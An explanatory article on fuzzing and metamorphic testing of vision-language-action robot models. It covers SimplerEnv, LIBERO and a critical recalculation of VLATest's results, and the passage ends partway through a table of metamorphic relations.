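# Fuzzing and metamorphic testing of vision-language-action models for robotic manipulation

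## What a vision-language-action model is and how its tests are generated

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the Pepsi can", into movements of a robot arm. A conventional factory robot needs a new program for each job, whereas a VLA model is supposed to need only a new instruction. Developers build most VLA models by taking a vision-language model, which has already been trained on huge numbers of images and texts, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks.

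Engineers find out what such a network will do mainly by running it, because no line of its code defines what a can is. A test needs a scene, which consists of the objects and their poses, the lighting, the camera, the arm's starting pose and the instruction. A run is one attempt at the task in that scene, and the success rate is the share of runs that complete the task. Small changes to a scene can greatly affect what the model does. In *VLATest*, a study of seven VLA models, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked a model called RT-1-X to pick up a Pepsi can. It succeeded when the can stood alone, but when a 7 Up can and a Red Bull can stood nearby, it picked up the 7 Up.

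A perturbation is a change that should leave the task doable, such as an extra can, a dimmer lamp or a different verb. Fuzzing and metamorphic testing, two techniques from software engineering, let researchers try thousands of perturbations without designing each by hand.

### From instruction to movement

In a simulator, the Pepsi can task goes like this:

1. The simulator puts the can on the table and the arm in its starting pose, and renders what the camera would see.
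2. The model takes in the image and the instruction. Many models also take in the state of the arm, for instance its joint angles.
3. The model outputs one or more actions. In the code that accompanies SimplerEnv, a widely used test environment, an action is seven numbers: three shift the gripper in space, three rotate it and one opens or closes it.
4. A controller converts the action into joint motions, and the arm moves a little way towards the can.
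5. The camera delivers a new image and the process returns to step 2, until the can is up or the run hits its step limit.

The limit varies with the set-up. LoongForge's *SimplerEnv WidowX Evaluation*, for example, allows 300 steps, or one minute at five commands a second.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, write the input at time $t$ as

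$$o_t = [I_1^t, \dots, I_n^t, \ell_t, \theta_t],$$

where the $I$ terms are camera images, $\ell_t$ is the instruction and $\theta_t$ is the state of the arm. The output is an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future movements:

$$AC_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}].$$

The positions and orientations that the gripper passes through while the robot carries out these chunks make up its trajectory.

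Models differ in how they produce the numbers. OpenVLA, an open-source model, takes a single image and the instruction and returns one action at a time. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the range of each of the seven numbers is divided into 256 bins, and the network picks a bin much as a language model picks the next word. The bins span the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't make every bin wider. The model produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card.

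The model π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) instead takes two or three images, the instruction and the joint angles, and returns 50 actions at once. It starts with random noise and refines it into those actions in ten steps. The robot can carry out up to 50 actions a second. If it carries out all 50 at that rate, it moves for a full second using one set of images.

Two features of this loop make testing harder. Each movement changes the next image, so a small early error can grow. For example, if the gripper comes down two centimetres to the left of the can, the next image may not closely match any in the training recordings. A model that starts from random noise can also behave differently in two runs of the same scene, so a single pass or failure is weak evidence.

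### The models that recur

The same few models turn up in most of the published tests.

- **RT-1**, from Google, is small, at 35 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Google trained it on 130,000 demonstrations of its own, and RT-1-X has the same design but learned from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many kinds of robot.
- **Octo**, from UC Berkeley, has 93 million parameters in its larger version and also refines noise into actions. Its developers trained it on 800,000 recorded episodes, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).
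- **OpenVLA** has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations. A later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs continuous numbers in place of bins, as *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes, and produces actions in chunks.
- **π0**, from the company Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data.
- **π0.5** is its 2025 successor, which the company built to cope with places outside its training data.
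- **SpatialVLA** adds an explicit representation of space to the usual design.
- **EO-1** is one of the five models that Valle and colleagues tested, in versions that its developers had fine-tuned for two different robots.
- **GR00T** is Nvidia's family of models for humanoid robots, though testers also run it on single arms. The versions in the tests are mostly N1.5 and N1.6.

### SimplerEnv and LIBERO

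Most of the tests run in a simulator, where a run takes seconds and breaks nothing. Two environments dominate.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SimplerEnv to test models trained on data from real robots. Models that do better in the simulator are meant to do better in reality too. SimplerEnv reproduces two real set-ups. In one, Google's robot picks up cans, moves objects next to each other and opens drawers. In the other, a smaller arm called the WidowX puts a spoon on a towel or an eggplant in a basket. SimplerEnv is built on the physics simulator SAPIEN and on ManiSkill2, an earlier benchmark with 20 families of tasks and more than 2,000 object models (*ManiSkill2*, 2023). The physics advances about 500 times per simulated second, while the model sends three commands a second to the Google robot and five to the WidowX.

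SimplerEnv has two modes. In "visual matching", a photograph of the real room fills the background and the simulated objects have textures taken from real ones. "Variant aggregation" varies the background, lighting, table texture and surrounding objects, then averages the results. This second mode is a modest robustness test, though people chose the variants by hand. Both modes are still in use, for instance in *E-TTS* (2026).

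A simulator can check success automatically because it tracks the position of every object. For "pick up the Pepsi can", the robot must grasp the right can and lift it at least 0.02 metres for five consecutive frames. The five-frame requirement is presumably meant to exclude cases where the gripper knocks the can upwards and drops it. Moving one object near another succeeds if the robot brings it within 0.05 metres, and putting one object into another succeeds if the first is completely inside the second.

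Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) originally built the second environment, LIBERO, to study robots that learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They wrote 130 tasks on top of the Robosuite simulator and recorded 50 human demonstrations of each. In each of three groups of ten, the tasks differ mainly in one way (where the objects are, which object to move, or what to do with it), and a fourth group of 100 tasks mixes these differences. VLA developers now commonly fine-tune a model on these demonstrations and report its success rate on the same tasks.

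A text file defines each LIBERO task by listing the objects, the region where each one may start, and a goal made of true-or-false statements. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the statements are "the top drawer is open" and "the bowl is in the top drawer", and the run succeeds once both are true. Liu and colleagues gave the robot at most 600 steps per run. A Pepsi can task in this format would need a starting region for the can and a goal such as "the can is in the basket".

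The starting regions are small. In the drawer task, the bowl starts within a square five centimetres wide, always at the same angle, and the cabinet's position varies within two centimetres. A model could score well after learning little more than one reaching motion with small corrections. Since the training demonstrations come from the same tasks, a high LIBERO score in unchanged scenes is a poor predictor of performance when the bowl starts elsewhere.

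### Why a few hand-made scenes tell little

SimplerEnv's standard can-lifting test places a Coke can at 25 positions in three orientations, for 75 runs, on an otherwise empty table. If the 75 scenes were a random sample of all scenes of that kind, a model that passed every run could still have a true failure rate of almost 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Its passes would also give no information about how it performs in a dim room or at a crowded table.

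Testing every combination becomes impractical with only a few factors. The same 75 poses for the Pepsi can, with five lighting levels and five camera positions, make 75 × 5 × 5 = 1,875 scenes. The set of objects that Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments has 18, which leaves 17 besides the Pepsi can. One extra object could be any of the 17, at any of the 24 free positions, in any of three orientations, so it multiplies the number of scenes by 1,224. Two extra objects multiply it by 675,648. Their runs took 19.8 seconds on average, which gives the times below if the scenes are run one after another.

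| Other objects on the table | Possible scenes | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,875 | about 10 hours |
| 1 | 2,295,000 | about 17 months |
| 2 | 1,266,840,000 | about 795 years |

Some of these scenes would place two objects so close together that they overlap, so the true count is somewhat lower. But position and brightness vary continuously, so any grid leaves out most of their values. ManiSkill's *Digital Twins* documentation reports that simulation runs up to ten times as fast on graphics cards as on ordinary processors. Even if the whole run were ten times as fast, testing the scenes with two extra objects would still take almost 80 years, and repeating tests to average out a model's randomness would add more time. Testers therefore have to sample scenes and decide how to choose them.

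### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means automatically generating many varied inputs to find failures. Programmers have long used three main forms of it on ordinary software.

Generation-based fuzzing builds each input from scratch, following a description of valid inputs. To test a calculator, for example, the fuzzer might assemble expressions from digits, operators and brackets. Eventually it produces something like 4/(3−3), which tests how the calculator handles division by zero.

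Mutation-based fuzzing alters inputs that already work. To test an image viewer, for example, the fuzzer changes a few bytes of an ordinary photo file, opens it in the viewer, and repeats this until the viewer crashes.

Coverage-guided fuzzing adds feedback by recording which parts of the viewer's code run for each altered photo. If a photo triggers a routine for a rare colour format that no earlier photo had reached, the fuzzer keeps that photo and alters it further. This gradually moves the search towards code that hasn't been tested yet.

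Generation-based and mutation-based fuzzing carry over to robots without much trouble. The test generator controls adjustable factors called operators, such as lighting intensity, camera position or the number of objects on the table. A generation-based fuzzer such as VLATest picks a value for each operator and assembles a new scene. A mutation-based fuzzer could instead move the lamp in a scene where the robot had successfully lifted a Pepsi can. Code coverage is harder to use as feedback because a VLA model performs nearly the same sequence of calculations whatever the picture shows, so the share of code that a test executes hardly changes from one scene to the next. Researchers who want feedback to guide the search need another signal, such as which parts of the table the tests have covered or where earlier runs failed.

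A second complication with robots is that some generated tests are impossible to pass. Every crash in an image viewer counts as a bug because the viewer should survive even a damaged file, but a robot's failure to pick up a can beyond its reach is not evidence of a fault in the model. The generator must therefore use valid perturbations, which preserve the meaning of the task and leave it physically solvable, or it will report failures the robot could not have avoided.

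In an adversarial attack, an attacker optimises image pixels or a printed patch to make the model fail. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, placed a small, colourful patch in the camera's view and cut success rates in simulated tasks by up to 100 per cent. Robustness testing, by contrast, uses only changes that could plausibly arise without an attacker, such as a lamp, a nudged camera or another person's wording of the instruction.

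### Test oracles and metamorphic testing

When a robot arm lifts the wrong can, the software doesn't crash or show an error message, so a test also needs a test oracle, a way of deciding whether a run passed. For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle only has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, ordered from smallest to largest. An oracle for a shop's search page is much harder to write, because nobody has a complete list of the products that a search for "kettle" should return. Testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

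The lift check in SimplerEnv is a symbolic oracle, which reads the states of the objects and the robot from the simulator and compares them with a goal. Valle and colleagues see two weaknesses in such oracles. First, someone has to define the goal for each instruction, usually through a fixed template, while people phrase the same request in many ways. Second, the oracle ignores how the robot reached the goal. An arm that takes a long detour and sweeps another can off the table still passes if the Pepsi can ends up two centimetres in the air for five frames.

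Metamorphic testing compares runs with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any one run. For example, the tester may not know which kettles the search page should list, but knows that applying the filter "under €30" should not add any kettles to the list. If the filtered search shows a kettle that was absent from the full results, there is a bug. The rule connecting the two searches is called a metamorphic relation. The original search is the source test, and the filtered search is the follow-up test. Valle and colleagues give a medical example: if a program finds certain lesions in a scan, it should still find all of them after an unrelated piece of image is attached to the scan.

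For the robot, the source test might be "pick up the Pepsi can" and the follow-up "grab the Pepsi can" in the same scene. The gripper should follow much the same path in both. If the tester moves the can ten centimetres to the left, the path should shift by a comparable amount. Neither rule is specific to cans, so both work for other objects and tasks. Both can also expose odd behaviour in runs that the symbolic oracle passes. Fuzzing and metamorphic testing are easy to combine because a fuzzer can generate the altered scenes and the tester can check the resulting runs against a metamorphic relation.

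The resulting verdict is less certain, because there is usually more than one good way to reach a can, and a model that starts from random noise may take two different paths in the same scene. The tester has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, which affects how many failures the method reports. Valle and colleagues therefore treat a broken relation as a sign of a potential fault, which may or may not have kept the robot from finishing the task.

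## How VLATest builds random scenes and what seven models did in them

VLATest generates each scene by drawing its parts at random. Wang, Zhou and colleagues first described it, with five experiments, in *Towards Testing and Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The version they presented in June 2025 at FSE, a software engineering conference, added a sixth experiment, on reworded instructions. The seven models they tested came out between December 2022 and June 2024, so the scores are dated. OpenVLA, the newest of the seven, generally had lower success rates than π0 and SpatialVLA in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025). Later studies still use the VLATest method for comparison.

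### The algorithm, with one scene as an example

VLATest has ten operators in four groups.

| Group | Operators |
|---|---|
| Target objects | type, position, orientation |
| Extra objects | number, type, position, orientation |
| Lighting | intensity |
| Camera | position, orientation |

Target objects are the ones the instruction names, so "put apple on plate" has two. VLATest has no operator for the arm's starting pose or for the instruction, which follows a fixed template for each task.

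Suppose a tester wants a scene for the task "put A on B", with two extra objects and with both optional changes switched on. The published algorithm has 24 lines, and the program works through them like this:

1. **Lines 1–3.** It shuffles the list of available objects, creates an empty set for target objects and another for extra objects, and sets the lamp and the camera to their default values.
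2. **Lines 4–10.** It takes an object off the list and draws a random position and orientation for it, then does the same with another object. Say these are a Pepsi can and a ball. A can won't stay on a ball, so the pair is on a list of invalid pairs and the program has to try again. The next two objects are an apple and a plate, which pass. The apple goes to (0.10, 0.20) and the plate to (0.30, 0.20), in metres from one corner of the table. They are 20 cm apart, and the minimum is 15 cm.
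3. **Lines 11–17.** It draws the extra objects in the same way. A 7 Up can at (0.15, 0.30) would stand only 11 cm from the apple, so the program needs another position and gets (0.10, 0.40). A Red Bull can fits at (0.30, 0.38).
4. **Lines 18–20.** Because the lighting option is on, it multiplies the lamp's intensity by a random factor, here 3.
5. **Lines 21–23.** Because the camera option is on, it moves the camera by 2 cm and turns it by 4, −1 and 3 degrees about its three axes.
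6. **Line 24.** It returns the finished scene.

Wang and colleagues then compared each new scene with the earlier ones to rule out duplicates, and never found any.

VLATest uses a handwritten list of invalid object pairs, and only for the tasks of putting one object on or into another. The paper's examples are an apple on a ball and an apple inside a Coke can. A person can go through the 306 ordered pairs of 18 objects in an afternoon, but the 56 objects in the experiment on unseen objects make 3,080 pairs.

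The minimum distance keeps objects from overlapping, and it should also prevent scenes in which the task is already complete at the start, such as when the apple is already on the plate. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* reused VLATest's symbolic oracle and had the runs checked by people, who found some "successes" in which the object had been inside its container from the start.

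Two parts of the published algorithm are presumably mistakes in the write-up. The loop in lines 4–10 never empties the set of target objects after an invalid pair, so the Pepsi can and the ball would stay in the example scene. Line 15 adds each new extra object to the set of target objects and stores the result as the set of extra objects, which, as written, would keep only the last extra object, the Red Bull can. Anyone repeating the experiments can use the generated scenes in Wang and colleagues' replication package instead of relying on the printed algorithm.

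The algorithm doesn't check that the arm can reach the target or that the gripper fits around it. It also ignores the results of earlier runs when it generates a scene, whereas *FATE-VLA* (2026) trains a statistical model on earlier runs to choose the next scene. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that random sampling was not the most efficient method. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate simulated spaces, VLATest still did better than two other existing methods, but the study's new method found 23 to 34 per cent more failures than VLATest.

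### Where the 78,604 runs come from

The four tasks are picking up an object, moving one object near another, putting one object on another, and putting one object into another. Three of the seven models are the same RT-1 network after roughly 1,000, 58,000 and 400,000 training steps, which Wang and colleagues call RT-1-1k, RT-1-58k and RT-1-400k. The other four are RT-1-X, two sizes of Octo, and OpenVLA.

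VLATest reports totals of 18,604 scenes and 78,604 runs. These totals match the design of the experiments, except that they leave out the reworded instructions.

| Experiment | Scenes | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Base success, with 0 to 3 extra objects | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| Fixed number of extra objects, from 0 to 4 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Unseen objects | 4,000 | 28,000 |
| Changed lighting | 4,302 | 4,302 |
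| Changed camera | 4,302 | 4,302 |
| **Published total** | **18,604** | **78,604** |
| Reworded instructions | reuses the 4,000 base scenes | 28,000 |

The computing time confirms this. At 19.8 seconds per run, 78,604 runs would take about 432 hours, but the 2025 version reports 586. Adding the 28,000 runs with reworded instructions brings the estimate to 586 hours.

So the study contains 10,000 different arrangements of objects, and the other 8,604 scenes are copies of some of these with either a different lamp setting or a different camera pose, but never both. VLATest can generate the example scene above, with its brighter lamp and shifted camera, but the study didn't include it. The study would have missed any failure that occurs only when the lamp and camera both change.

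### Base success

For the first experiment, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes per task from ManiSkill2's 18 default objects, with default lighting and camera. The table shows the share of scenes in which each model completed the task.

| Model | Released | Pick up | Move near | Put on | Put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-1k | Dec 2022 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RT-1-58k | Dec 2022 | 28.2% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
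| RT-1-400k | Dec 2022 | 34.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| RT-1-X | Oct 2023 | 19.5% | 5.8% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Octo-small | Dec 2023 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Octo-base | Dec 2023 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA | Jun 2024 | 5.9% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Average | | 12.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Across all four tasks, the models completed about 5 per cent of their runs. RT-1's developers had reported 92 per cent for the fully trained network on six skills of their own, and OpenVLA's had reported 71 per cent on the WidowX arm. The tasks and scenes differ, so RT-1's 92 and 34.4 per cent are not directly comparable, but the drop does show that a developer's own figure is a poor guide to performance on a table with randomly placed objects.

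The averages are a poor summary because they give RT-1-1k, which had barely begun its training, the same weight as the finished network. Without RT-1-1k, the pick-up average would be 14.8 per cent.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the last three tasks are harder because they involve two objects and several steps of reasoning. A different robot arm could also explain the near-zero scores in the two "put" tasks. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, the first two tasks use Google's robot and the last two use the WidowX. If VLATest has the same split, as its basis in SimplerEnv suggests, then the three RT-1 versions, which learned from Google's own demonstrations, were moving an unfamiliar arm in the "put" tasks. The version trained for 58,000 steps grasped the right object only 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of the time in those tasks, but managed 44.5 per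 cent in the pick-up task.

The study also recorded how far each run got. In the pick-up task, the models grasped the right object in 23.3 per cent of runs on average, lifted it in 15.7 per cent and held it up long enough in 12.8 per cent. Success rates fell much more steeply between stages in the put-in task. For example, Octo-small grasped the right object in 34.6 per cent of scenes but got it into the container in 1.1 per cent.

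Wang and colleagues conclude from these losses that the models have trouble interpreting instructions that need several actions in a row. The step counts aren't enough to show this, because they don't distinguish a misunderstood instruction from a clumsy movement, such as letting a can slip out of the gripper between grasp and lift.

As a possible remedy, VLATest split the put-in task's instruction in two, first "pick up [object]" and then "put [object] into [object]", and ran the 1,000 scenes again. The share of runs in which the robot moved the right object rose from 0.6 to 6.2 per cent on average, but the share of completed tasks fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The split therefore helped the robots move the right object, but final placement remained at least as hard as before.

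### Extra objects

In this experiment, each task had 100 scenes for each number of extra objects from zero to four, which gave 700 runs per number across the seven models. Average success in the pick-up task fell from 17.3 per cent with no extra objects to 8.3 per cent with four. In the move-near task it fell from 8.3 per cent to either 1.1 or 2.3 per cent (Wang and colleagues report both figures). Success in the "put" tasks started at about 1 per cent, which was too low to show a trend.

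Much of the drop in performance comes at the first step, grasping the right object. In the pick-up task, the models did this in 199 of 700 runs with no extra objects and in 107 with four. In the put-on task, the count fell from 137 to 78, which is 57 per cent of the original number, although the paper reports 47.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested whether extra objects cause more trouble when they resemble the target, as when RT-1-X mixed up the 7 Up can and the Pepsi can. They compared scenes with similar objects (drinks cans of different brands, or cubes of different colours) with the rest and found no significant difference in any of the four tasks, with p-values between 0.44 and 0.66. This means very little for the "put" tasks, because a test can't detect much when about one run in a hundred succeeds. For the pick-up task, it is better evidence that clutter does harm even when the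 extra objects look quite different from the target.

### Unseen objects

Wang and colleagues generated another 1,000 scenes per task, taking the target and extra objects from the YCB set, 56 everyday objects that robotics laboratories use as a common standard. None of these objects appear in the Open X-Embodiment recordings. Average success fell from 12.8 to 3.3 per cent for picking up, from 6.0 to 2.0 for moving near, from 1.2 to 0.4 for putting on, and from 0.5 to 0.4 for putting in.

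To find out where runs went wrong, they defined a transfer rate, the share of runs that get through step $n$ among those that got through the step before it:

$$Tr_n = \frac{\text{success rate at step } n}{\text{success rate at step } n-1},$$

with 100 per cent as the rate at step 0. For RT-1-400k picking up familiar objects, the three transfer rates are 48.4 per cent for the grasp, 41.0/48.4 = 85 per cent for the lift and 34.4/41.0 = 84 per cent for the hold.

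Across the seven models, only the transfer rate for the grasp was significantly lower with unseen objects, and only in the pick-up and move-near tasks (p = 0.011 and 0.007). Once a model had grasped an unseen object, it did about as well as with a familiar one. Wang and colleagues infer that the models fail to recognise the new objects. They may be right, but the grasp step requires both finding the object and closing the gripper around it, and the unseen YCB objects also differ from the 18 default ones in shape and size. Comparing unseen and familiar objects that are equally easy to grasp would distinguish a recognition problem from a gripping problem. It is also unclear how new the YCB objects were to the three RT-1 versions, whose training data Wang and colleagues describe as unpublished.

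### Reworded instructions

For the last experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten rewordings of each task's standard instruction, and two members of the team checked that these kept the original meaning. They then reran every base scene with a randomly chosen rewording of its task's instruction.

The average success rate in the pick-up task fell by a third, from 12.8 to 8.6 per cent. RT-1-X's rate fell by almost half, from 19.5 to 10.1 per cent, while OpenVLA's rose slightly, from 5.9 to 6.4 per cent. In the move-near task, the average across the seven models fell from 6.0 to 5.1 per cent, a drop of about 15 per cent, although the paper reports a drop of 1.7 per cent. RT-1-58k's rate in that task fell from 10.9 to 6.4 per cent.

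Wang and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's steadiness to Llama 2, the large language model it contains. This is plausible, but OpenVLA was the only one of the seven models with a large language model, and it also differs from the others in size and training data. They also report that OpenVLA succeeded in 17.6 per cent of scenes with the wording "place [object A] near [object B]", while no other model got above 5 per cent. With ten wordings spread over 1,000 scenes, that figure comes from about 100 runs and could easily be seven points off in either direction, so it doesn't show that this wording works better than the standard one, which scored 12.7 per cent.

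### Lighting and camera changes, recalculated

The lighting and camera experiments use a different measure, the retention rate. Wang and colleagues took the 1,434 runs that had succeeded in the base experiment and repeated each one three times with a change, using the same model as before. If $P_0$ is the number of scenes that a model passed originally and $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are the numbers that it still passed in the three repeats, then

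$$\text{retention rate} = \frac{(P_1 + P_2 + P_3)/3}{P_0}.$$

VLATest randomly multiplied or divided the lamp's intensity by a factor of up to 20. The researchers inspected the most extreme images and judged that a person could still recognise the objects. VLATest also randomly rotated the camera by up to 5 degrees about each axis and shifted it by up to 5 cm. For a camera one metre from the table, even a 5-degree turn moves the centre of the view by almost 9 cm.

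Overall retention was 61.3 per cent with changed lighting and 34.0 per cent with a changed camera. Both figures match the counts for each model and task, but some of the totals for single models do not.

| Model | Scenes passed originally | Lighting, published | Lighting, recalculated | Camera, published | Camera, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1-1k | 21 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
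| RT-1-58k | 391 | 51.1% | **64.2%** | 30.2% | **37.9%** |
| RT-1-400k | 444 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| RT-1-X | 279 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Octo-small | 54 | 17.2% | 17.2% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Octo-base | 28 | 19.3% | 19.3% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| OpenVLA | 217 | 77.9% | **82.5%** | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| All | 1,434 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 34.0% | 34.0% |

RT-1-58k passed 282 pick-up scenes and 109 move-near scenes, for a total of 391, but the VLATest paper reports 491 and divides by that number in both the lighting and camera experiments. Only 391 is consistent with the overall total of 1,434. OpenVLA's counts under changed lighting are 21, 127, 20 and 11, which add up to 179, but the paper reports 169. In the camera experiment, the paper reports 39.3 retained scenes for RT-1-58k, but the figures for each task add up to 148.3. The errors were already in the first version, from September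 2024. Correcting them moves RT-1-58k from fifth place to third under changed lighting, and past OpenVLA into second place under a changed camera.

A larger problem appears when the same counts are grouped by task.

| Task | Scenes passed originally | Retention, lighting | Retention, camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 895 | 45.1% | 40.9% |
| Move near | 423 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| Put on | 79 | 69.2% | 8.1% |
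| Put in | 37 | 45.1% | 4.3% |

In the pick-up task, lighting changes lowered performance almost as much as camera changes. The gap between 61.3 and 34.0 per cent comes from the other three tasks, where lighting hardly affected most models. OpenVLA passed all 474 of its runs in those tasks (158 scenes, three repeats each), and RT-1-58k passed all three repeats of its 109 move-near scenes. Excluding the two Octo models, the remaining five retained 98.9 per cent of their scenes in these three tasks and 45.5 per cent in the pick-up task.

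The changed lighting may not have reached the camera image in those three tasks. Under it, OpenVLA failed almost two thirds of the pick-up scenes it had previously passed but none of its 127 move-near scenes, which is odd because both tasks involve the same robot, the same kinds of object and the same range of intensities. If the image had stayed the same, a model without a random step would repeat its earlier success, and this is close to what happened. The two Octo models did fail most of their previously passed scenes, but they start from random noise and could have failed on a second attempt under any light. However, RT-1-400k and RT-1-X each failed a few scenes in these tasks, so perhaps the light did change and had little effect on the models. The scenes and the lighting script are public, and comparing the first camera image of one move-near scene at normal and at twentyfold intensity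 would show whether the light changed.

The answer also affects the models' ranking. Wang and colleagues call OpenVLA the most robust model to lighting and attribute this to its two image-processing components, which were trained on a very wide range of images. In the pick-up task, where lighting clearly had an effect, OpenVLA retained 36 per cent of its scenes, while RT-1-58k retained 50 per cent, RT-1-400k 47 and RT-1-X 40. OpenVLA therefore ranks first only because of the three tasks in which its results didn't change. RT-1-1k ranks second for the same reason, since 14 of its 21 scenes came from the move-near task.

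SimplerEnv's photographic background complicates both experiments. Li and colleagues compose each image as

$$I' = M \odot I_{\text{sim}} + (1 - M) \odot I_{\text{real}},$$

where the mask $M$ picks out the pixels of the robot and the movable objects, $I_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's rendering and $I_{\text{real}}$ is a photograph of the real room. Wang and colleagues say that they chose this version of the simulator for its realistic images. If the photograph was in place during these runs, a stronger lamp brightened the can and the arm but not the room behind them. A shifted camera likewise moved the can and the arm while the photograph stayed where it was. A real lamp or a real nudge would do neither. Li and colleagues suspect that such mismatches within an image can themselves reduce a model's performance, so the 34.0 per cent may be too pessimistic. They did find, however, that moving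 the camera considerably hurt two versions of RT-1 on a real robot too, whereas changes in lighting had a minor effect.

The 61.3 per cent also depends on the range of lighting tested. The models retained around 70 per cent of their scenes when the lamp was less than 2.5 times as bright as normal, but only about 40 per cent when it was more than 8 times as bright. Dimming did less harm, and at 0.15 of the normal intensity they retained about 60 per cent. If the brightening factors were spread evenly between 1 and 20, more than 60 per cent were above 8. Few kitchens or workshops vary that much, and the same models would have retained more of their scenes over a narrower range.

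Wang and colleagues attribute the Octo models' low retention under camera changes to a small training set of about 65,000 demonstrations. But the review of aerial and bimanual robots cited earlier puts Octo's training set at 800,000 episodes, which would make it larger than RT-1's. OpenVLA doesn't fit the explanation either, since it learned from many more demonstrations than RT-1-400k but retained fewer scenes.

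### One run per scene

Each model attempted each base scene only once. Wang and colleagues argue that this has little effect on their findings because they wanted to measure a model's overall performance, not whether it passes a particular scene. They are right about average success. With 1,000 scenes, RT-1-400k's success rate of 34.4 per cent is accurate to about three points either way, and repeating the same scenes would add less information than generating new ones.

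The argument fails for retention rates, which depend on exactly which scenes a model passed. A model with an even chance of passing each of 100 scenes will pass about 50. If the tester reruns those 50 unchanged, the model will pass about 25, so its retention rate will be about 50 per cent without any perturbation. The Octo models come closest to this situation. Li and colleagues averaged Octo's success over three random seeds for this reason, and with base success rates between 0 and 2.2 per cent, many of its passes in VLATest may have been luck. Its retention rates of 9 to 19 per cent can't be attributed to changes in lighting or camera until someone repeats the unchanged scenes as a control.

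Newer models often have the same random step. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated a whole evaluation of Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 ten times. The overall success rate varied less with more trials per episode, but it still fluctuated by 2 to 3 per cent because of randomness in how the model produces actions.

Retention rates have a second limitation, because the tester repeats only the scenes in which the model succeeded. A brighter lamp might turn some failures into successes, but the retention rate would not count them. The experiment with reworded instructions did repeat every scene, and OpenVLA's success rate in the put-in task rose from 1.1 to 2.0 per cent.

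### Trajectory coverage

To judge whether 1,000 scenes per task were enough, Wang and colleagues adapted a measure called trajectory coverage from work on self-driving cars. They defined it as the share of positions on the table at which the test set has placed the target object. They ruled out neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, because it could take too much computing for models of this size.

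Ten scenes covered 9 to 10 per cent of the table, depending on the task, 100 scenes covered 62 to 66 per cent, and 1,000 covered all of it. Wang and colleagues took full coverage as a sign that their scenes were sufficient, though they concede elsewhere that coverage may not be the best measure.

Simple probability produces nearly the same numbers. If the table consists of $K$ equal cells and each scene puts the target in a random one, the expected coverage after $n$ scenes is

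$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

With $K = 100$, this comes to 9.6 per cent for 10 scenes, 63.4 per cent for 100 and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. The match suggests that the table was divided into about 100 cells. It also means that any generator that scatters objects evenly would reach almost full coverage at 1,000 scenes, whatever else it did.

A position counts as covered once any target object has appeared there, regardless of orientation or lighting. In the pick-up task, 18 objects and 100 cells make 1,800 combinations, so 1,000 scenes must miss at least 800 of them. The test set could have full coverage even if the Pepsi can never appeared within reach of the arm's left side. A thousand scenes with one object, one lamp setting and one camera pose could also score 100 per cent.

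## Metamorphic testing that compares the robot's path before and after a change

Valle and colleagues compare the gripper's paths, whereas symbolic oracles such as VLATest's check only where the objects end up. They run a scene, change one thing in it, run it again and measure how far apart the two paths are. The comparison needs only the gripper's positions, which a real robot can calculate from its joint angles. They presented the method at ICST, a software testing conference, in May 2026.

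### The five relations

In this section, $\tau(P, E)$ is the path the gripper takes when the model receives instruction $P$ in environment $E$, and $d_F$ is the distance between two paths. The subscripts $s$ and $f$ stand for the source test and the follow-up test, and $\delta$ is a tolerance in metres.

| Relation | Change | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "pick the apple" becomes "grab the apple" | $d_F(\tau(P_s,E),\ \tau(P_f,E)) \lesssim \delta$ |
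| Added object | another object appears, away from the target | $d_F(\tau(P,E_s),\ \tau(P,E_f)) \lesssim \delta$ |
| Brightness | the scene becomes slightly brighter or darker | $d_F(\tau(P,E_s),\ \tau(P,E_f)) \lesssim \delta$ |
| Negated instruction | "pick the apple" becomes "don't pick the apple" | $d_F(\tau(P_s,E),\ \tau(P_f,E)) \gtrsim \delta$ |
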